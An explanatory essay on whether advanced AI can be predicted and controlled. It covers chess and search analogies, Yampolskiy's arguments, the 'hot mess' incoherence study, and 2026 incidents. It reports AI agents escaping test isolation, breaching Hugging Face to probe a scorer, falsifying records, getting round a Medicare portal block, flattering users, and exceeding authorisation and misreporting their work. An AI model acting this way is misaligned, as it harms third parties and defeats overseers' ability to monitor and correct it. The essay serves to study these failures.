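In 2008 Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about chess to argue that the unpredictability of intelligence differs from that of noise. In it, someone shows him a series of positions and asks what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would play in each. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he assigns probabilities to several moves. In this scenario his probabilities are reliable, meaning that his 10% guesses are right about one time in ten. A computer then plays chess by choosing its moves at random with the same probabilities.

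Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is the same whether he faces this random player or Kasparov, but he expects to beat the random player easily and to lose to Kasparov. When the random player makes a move he thought very unlikely, he assumes it has blundered, but when Kasparov makes one, he assumes Kasparov has seen something he missed.

Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose every position contains one move that looks terrible to Yudkowsky, such as giving up the queen, and that this move is actually the best one in 1 position out of 20. Kasparov recognises these positions and plays the move only there. Yudkowsky can't tell which positions these are, so he always gives the move a 5% chance, which matches how often Kasparov plays it. The random player also makes the move 5% of the time, but in any position. Both opponents therefore surprise Yudkowsky equally often, but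 all of Kasparov's surprises are good moves, while 19 out of 20 of the random player's are blunders. The chance that the random player gets through a 40-move game without such a blunder is (1 − 0.05 × 0.95)⁴⁰, or about 14%.

The random player is even weaker than Yudkowsky, because it only sometimes makes the move that he considers best and would play himself.

Yudkowsky's probabilities leave out how Kasparov's choice depends on features of the position that Yudkowsky can't see. If Yudkowsky could calculate as well as Kasparov, he would make different forecasts for the two opponents.

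A predictable result doesn't by itself show that a player is intelligent, since someone who picks legal chess moves at random will almost certainly lose to a competent player. To predict that Kasparov will win, Yudkowsky has to know that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, whichever part of the city they start from. If the friend secretly wanted to take him somewhere else, the same driving skill would get him there just as reliably.

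### How noise and search get past a safeguard

Suppose a company's program chooses among a million delivery schedules. The developers have blocked every schedule that breaks the speed limit but have overlooked one that sends a lorry across a school playground. If the program picks a schedule at random each day, it will choose this one about once in a million days, but if it compares all the schedules and picks the fastest, it will choose this one on the first day if crossing the playground saves the most time.

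A limited search falls between these cases. If the program draws k schedules at random and uses the fastest of them, the chance that it sends the lorry across the playground is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᵏ

The chance of the accident is about 0.1% for a thousand draws, 63% for a million and 99.3% for five million. A faster computer therefore makes the accident more likely, even with the same goal and safeguards. Random numbers have no connection to gaps in a safeguard, but a search selects any gap that improves the score. This can happen even if the program contains no information about playgrounds.

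Search is safer than randomness if the score reflects what people want. If the developers subtracted a large penalty from the score of every schedule that endangers children, a program that compares all the schedules would never choose the playground route, while the random program still would occasionally. Similarly, strong chess programs almost never give away their queen for nothing.

The comparison with random number generators is therefore reassuring only when a searching program has the intended goal or can take only limited actions. A chess program meets both conditions. Its owner wants it to win, and it can only move pieces on a board, so the worst it could do with the wrong goal is lose games. The digital creatures that exploited errors in their simulator had the wrong goal, but they could do no harm outside the simulator. Wiener's machine for directing a nuclear war might meet neither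 condition.

Limiting a program's actions is harder outside board games. Developers who write a list of forbidden actions have to think of each dangerous one in advance. A list of permitted actions avoids this, but developers still have to know what those actions can lead to, and nobody could list everything that might follow from sending an email.

Yampolskiy describes an extreme version of the difficulty, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call *strong cognitive uncontainability*. A system has this property if it can succeed by means that people didn't imagine and wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to work. Proponents of the idea consider it most plausible in rich and poorly understood areas such as human psychology. In better-understood areas, people can rule some things out. For example, they can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into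 gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's proof that people can't predict a system smarter than themselves has the following steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

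The argument works only if the person in step 1 can predict *all* the decisions, since predicting some of them doesn't make her as smart as the system. A chess player in check may have only one legal move, and a beginner can predict it with certainty. A beginner who could predict 39 of Kasparov's 40 moves might still lose every game because of the remaining one. The argument therefore doesn't show whether people would fail to predict 99% of a superintelligence's decisions or only 1%.

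Steps 2 and 3 also fail if the person uses a computer. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can run it to find its next move and play that move herself, but this doesn't make her as good at chess as the program. The proof is more convincing if she has to make her predictions without a computer, but developers can use one. A copy helps less when the system receives inputs from the outside world.

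Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions can still be better than chance, but he thinks their accuracy has a general limit, which matters most for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. The random chess player is a counterexample, since its moves surprise Yudkowsky as often as Kasparov's do, but it is no better at chess than Yudkowsky.

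A flawless version of the proof would rule out exact prediction of a superintelligence, but it wouldn't show that people can't control one, since the self-balancing scooter stays upright without exact prediction. Yampolskiy's examples of unpredictable systems include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and other games. He points out that their developers couldn't foresee every move, only that the programs would play to win. But the developers wanted them to win, so both programs did what their makers intended despite being unpredictable.

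He says that developers of a future general AI are in "exactly the same situation", because they may know its goal but not its plan. Their situation could well be worse, because developers who train a neural network can't be sure which goal it has learned, whereas Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code.

His remark about side effects is a better argument than the proof. He claims that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable result, and that most of them are unsafe. The delivery program, for example, gets the parcels there on time but sends the lorry across the playground. Someone who can predict only the intended result doesn't know what else will happen on the way, so she can't yet tell whether the program is safe to use.

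### Vinge's principle

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that authors who tried to imagine the distant future increasingly met "an opaque wall". He thought that creating intelligence greater than our own would make the future unknowable. *Vinge's principle* is the narrower claim that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. One consequence, which Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, a website about AI theory, is that people who design a system more intelligent than themselves have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do.

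A programmer can check from a chess program's code that it will make only legal moves in every game, and can estimate its strength from test games. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggest that people may likewise be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter system by inspecting its design. Inspection is harder for a neural network because nobody can read its weights like code.

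Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the state of mind of someone considering a highly intelligent program. She becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. Elo ratings fit this description, as long as she knows which result the program is searching for.

Yampolskiy also reviews more ambitious claims about what people could still predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He adds that its values would largely determine the future, and that people might influence those values because they would create the superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a process can have a predictable large-scale pattern even when nobody can predict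 its details without running it. These claims suggest that people could predict some things about a superintelligence, but they are too general for a developer to use in judging whether a particular plan is safe.

### The case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, although computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. He admits that those who call it unsolvable haven't offered rigorous proofs either. He also quotes opposing views, including that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve such a problem are only weak evidence that it is impossible.

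Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that a solution for it would also work for easier cases. This is a sensible way to look for a general solution, but failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that people can't control weaker systems. He accepts that a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

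He distinguishes four types of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop:

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for a request and takes the passenger to a gym, because it has calculated that exercise would be good for him.

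Yampolskiy argues that people who keep control of an AI may give it harmful orders, while people who hand their decisions to it lose control. He concludes that neither option provides both control and safety.

The dilemma depends partly on how Yampolskiy defines the problem, which is how humanity can remain "safely in control". A passenger who orders his car to hit somebody is dangerous because he has control of it. Implicit control also combines the two options better than Yampolskiy allows, since the passenger decides that the car will stop and the car chooses a safe place.

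He has a stronger reply to the suggestion that partial control might be enough. He says that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is an exaggeration, since a 1% risk is better than a 10% risk. But a small risk adds up if people take it repeatedly. If a system had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

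Yampolskiy also reproduces an argument about control of *all* AI systems. Even if someone proved that a powerful program is safe, another person could remove the safeguards from a copy and distribute it, or build a similar program without any. This is a serious concern about who has access to powerful software, but it doesn't depend on unpredictability, because a person could also remove the safeguards from a program whose every output is known in advance.

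The paper divides methods of control into *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, and *motivational control*, which aims to give it harmless goals. These correspond to the two conditions under which a search is safe. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control can only be a temporary measure for a superintelligence, which makes the goal the more important condition. Everitt and Hutter, whom he quotes, are more hopeful because designers choose the goal. Their reasoning has the same weakness as argument B, since a designer may choose one goal and still train a system that pursues another.

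### The "hot mess" study

A language model might fail in the same way every time, like a search with the wrong goal, or in a different way each time, like noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each kind of failure occurs. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Their method divides a model's error into two parts:

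error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For software tasks, the right result is code that passes every test. If a model's code passes a given test in a fraction p of attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Two models could have the same error rate on ten tests but fail in different ways.

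| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 always passes eight tests and always fails two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Model 2 passes each test in 80% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

A single run of the tests is enough to find both of Model 1's faults, but trying again won't help its owner. Model 2 may fail a test tomorrow that it passes today, so its owner can't rely on a single run. But if she can check the results, she can repeat a failed attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing the same test three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

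Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples given with each question.

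The clearest finding was that errors were less consistent when models wrote longer reasoning or took more actions. Since models also reason longer about harder questions, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were much less consistent in the attempts with more reasoning.

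Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though this last trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing network size reduced bias much faster than variance. They interpret this as a sign that larger networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. This result is weak evidence about AI systems that act in the world, because the networks learned only to copy another program's steps in a single artificial task.

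The paper also includes an earlier survey, in which people judged more intelligent animals, machines and organisations to be less coherent. Only 15 people took part, and 4 of them just supplied the names to be ranked.

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also recommend paying more attention to badly chosen training goals.

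### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique by the pseudonymous writer RobertM, objects that Anthropic's paper gives too much weight to the cases where larger models were less consistent. He says larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the comparisons. He also points out that error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a model fails. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it would almost never make a mistake.

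In the discussion below the critique, members of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications, and they have since revised their summary. They still defend the finding about longer reasoning and say that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

Another commenter called the main finding trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and therefore to more variance. But for a single software test, the variance p(1 − p) divided by the error 1 − p is p, so error-incoherence falls as the model fails more often. Harder tasks increase mistakes of both kinds, and only measurement can show which kind increases faster.

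The cause of the finding is less certain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

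Error-incoherence also depends on which results the researchers compare. Kasparov's moves differ from game to game, but he keeps winning. If a program stole from a company by a different method each time, comparing its methods would show mostly variance, even though comparing the company's bank balances would show mostly bias. One commenter made a related point about games such as poker, where the best strategy includes random choices. Inconsistent actions are therefore weak evidence that a system has no consistent goal.

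Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training goals for these tasks were not seriously wrong, so their study couldn't detect a fault like the one in the delivery program, which does exactly what its score rewards. They acknowledge this and worry that where people have specified the training goal badly, the difference between that goal and the intended one could account for most of the error as models become more capable. The study also couldn't detect a system that behaved well during tests to pursue another goal later. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail differently.

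The researchers showed that averaging answers can reduce inconsistent errors. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the total error from 0.20 to 0.05, of which 0.04 is squared bias. Averaging would not help a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It is also rarely practical for actions in the real world, because a program that has deleted a file usually can't return to the earlier state and try again.

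## Stopping and correcting a system after it does something unforeseen

Even if nobody can foresee what an AI system will do, people may be able to correct it afterwards. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project relies on this point in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where he is a professor, one of his examples is a program that played a boat-racing video game and got more points by circling than by winning the race. Mueller attributes this behavior to the way the game rewarded the program and sees no sign of autonomy in it. If a machine does something wrong, he says, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem".

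As a hypothetical example of such a repair, suppose each target on the course is worth 10 points, and a boat that races to the finish in two minutes hits 40 of them, for 400 points. Three of the targets are close together and reappear after each hit, so a boat can circle through them every six seconds, completing 20 circles in two minutes and scoring 600. An engineer might add a 1,000-point bonus for finishing, which raises the racing boat's total to 1,400. But if the game has no time limit, a boat that circles for five minutes scores 1,500, so training could still favour circling. Counting each target only once would work, because circling would then earn only 30 points in total.

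The engineer can try again if a repair fails, because the boat exists only in a game. Anyone watching can see it circling, and it does no damage while she thinks about the scoring.

### What correction requires

Outside a game, correcting a system depends on four conditions:

1. Somebody notices the behaviour and recognises it as a fault.
2. They have enough time to act before it does serious harm.
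3. They know what to change, or have an earlier version to go back to.
4. They still hold the system, so they can stop or replace every copy of it.

According to Chin and colleagues, rigid decisions and interventions at the wrong moment can also make a control loop fail. The condition about time amounts to an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until irreversible harm

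Two of the four times are measured from the start of the misbehaviour; the time to decide and the time to stop are not. The right side is unlimited for the boat but only about a second for the self-balancing scooter, which is why old measurements caused the scooter so much trouble.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

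OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the correction. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

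OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its tests measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the fault, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it also measured whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

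The company tentatively attributed the flattery to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial. Staff could restore the old version without knowing which change was to blame, but the rollback couldn't reverse anything users had already done on the new version's advice.

"We can't predict every issue", OpenAI wrote afterwards. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release.

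### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents from accessing the internet or each other.

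The agents got around both restrictions. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

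The agents' aim resembled the boat's. To pass a task, an agent had to submit data meant to prove that it had broken into a target program. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the data without breaking in, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

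OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI traces this kind of cheating to the boat race, which its researchers described a decade earlier. The general type of failure was therefore familiar, though nobody had predicted an attack on another company.

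OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people leading the response still didn't understand why the message board mattered. By the next day, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

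OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's online summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm while agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. That alarm led staff to make the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

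From 8 July, OpenAI had about three days to prevent the break-in, but it didn't get the decisive alarm until 11 days had passed. It already had programs that monitor what agents write while they reason, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

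Monitoring is also harder when a system can interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, on a small scale, because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused mainly on the week of the attack, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

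OpenAI could still stop its models once it understood what was happening. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work with the model family most responsible and locked away its weights. It took until 29 July to find and shut down the last copy, a saved version still running on the company's own computers.

Finding out what to change took longer. OpenAI discovered that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. The company is now adding training that rewards agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

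It also adopted a stricter rule for severe alarms, under which staff have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face's timeline records 17,613 actions by the agents over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. At that rate, agents could take about 70 more actions during the 30 minutes.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded far faster than in July, and most of the delay now came after the alert.

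### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned of an earlier break-in only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked some of its requests. The agent found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

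Nobody noticed at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
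|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

OpenAI emailed its message to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

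By then, the remaining problem was the flaw in the portal, not stopping the agent. OpenAI could change its models, but only the Australian agency could repair the portal, and it couldn't begin until it knew about the flaw. It took 84 days for the agency to see the warning, and about 30 of those days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. A prompt phone call would have shortened those 30 days, but a better forecast of what agents might do would not have.

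### GPT-6.1 Astra

In internal tests before the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). News that OpenAI had shelved the model came out on 28 September.

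Testers had noticed the problem in time, and OpenAI still held the only copies of the model, but it didn't yet know what to change. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the company had to investigate why the new model had become worse at respecting limits. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between the two.

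Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. In 90, the obstacle is an ordinary difficulty, such as a missing file that the agent is allowed to replace. In the other 10, it is a limit, such as a refused password. An agent that gives up at every obstacle respects all the limits but fails 90 tasks it could have completed, while one that never gives up completes those 90 but breaks the limit in the other 10. Training that rewards only finished tasks favours the second agent. To complete the 90 tasks and respect the 10 limits, an agent has to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, and engineers can't write a simple rule for that.

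Shelving the model protected users from its faults, but also meant nobody benefited from its improvements. OpenAI could decide whether anyone used the model, but could not yet make it behave as intended.

### Published weights

OpenAI could restore, lock away or shelve these models because it kept them on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it.

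After a maker publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. A Marketing AI Institute article about GPT-4o quotes a comment that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back". The model is still exactly as predictable for its maker, because publication doesn't change the weights. It may even become more predictable for outsiders, who can now run their own copies.

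A model's maker can publish a corrected version, but everyone who has a copy decides whether to switch. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% switch, 100 faulty copies remain, and their owners can pass them on. If the fault is that the model helps with break-ins, the people who keep the old version may be the ones who want that help. The maker is then in much the same position as The DAO's developers, who could work out what their program would do but couldn't edit it.

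Publishing a model's weights gives other people some control over correcting it. A business that runs its own copy can stop it, retrain it or go back to an earlier version without waiting for the maker, and would get an update like the one to GPT-4o only if it chose to install it. Outside researchers can also examine the weights for faults. But nobody can correct all the copies at once, which matters little unless a fault harms people other than the one running the model.

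### Failures of prediction and failures of control

Each of the four incidents involved a failure of prediction, but control failed to very different degrees.

| | When the developer noticed | Failure of prediction | Failure of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days after the release began | Tests missed the flattery | Short, since OpenAI restored the old version within days |
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days after the break-in | Nobody foresaw an organised attack | Serious, since tests continued despite warnings |
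| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days after the break-in | Nobody foresaw the break-in | Serious, since nobody noticed and the warning came late |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | Training had an unintended effect | Limited, since OpenAI could withhold the model but not yet repair it |
| Faulty model with published weights | At any time | None, if the maker knows the fault | Permanent, since the maker can't recall the copies |

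The GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra cases were mainly failures of prediction, while the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins were failures of both prediction and control. A known fault in a published model would be a failure of control alone. At Hugging Face, the failure of control did not follow from the failure of prediction. Staff already knew on 27 June that agents were doing things OpenAI had not permitted, so they could have stopped the run then without foreseeing what the agents would do in July.

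Mueller published his paper before the incidents of 2026, and he could reasonably claim that they support him. In every case where the agents were still running, people stopped them. OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to rewards, impossible tasks and missing safeguards, all of which people had chosen and could change. In a later test, a model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Mueller also favours specific rules for specific uses of AI, and one such rule, a legal deadline for reporting break-ins, would have addressed much of the Medicare delay. He argues that an AI system would need robots and its own power supply to escape human control, and OpenAI's agents did depend on computers that people could switch off.

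These are good answers to the claim that nobody controls AI systems, but they don't show that people will correct a system in time. The agents didn't need robots to break into Hugging Face, and the attack wasn't an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That figure doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because it doesn't include the number of runs without one.

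Mueller claims that computer scientists can reprogram a faulty machine, but also does not say how long they will take. In July the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. OpenAI now wants software to shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person to decide. Its engineers would have to make sure in advance that the software recognises the right cases, including some that nobody has seen before.
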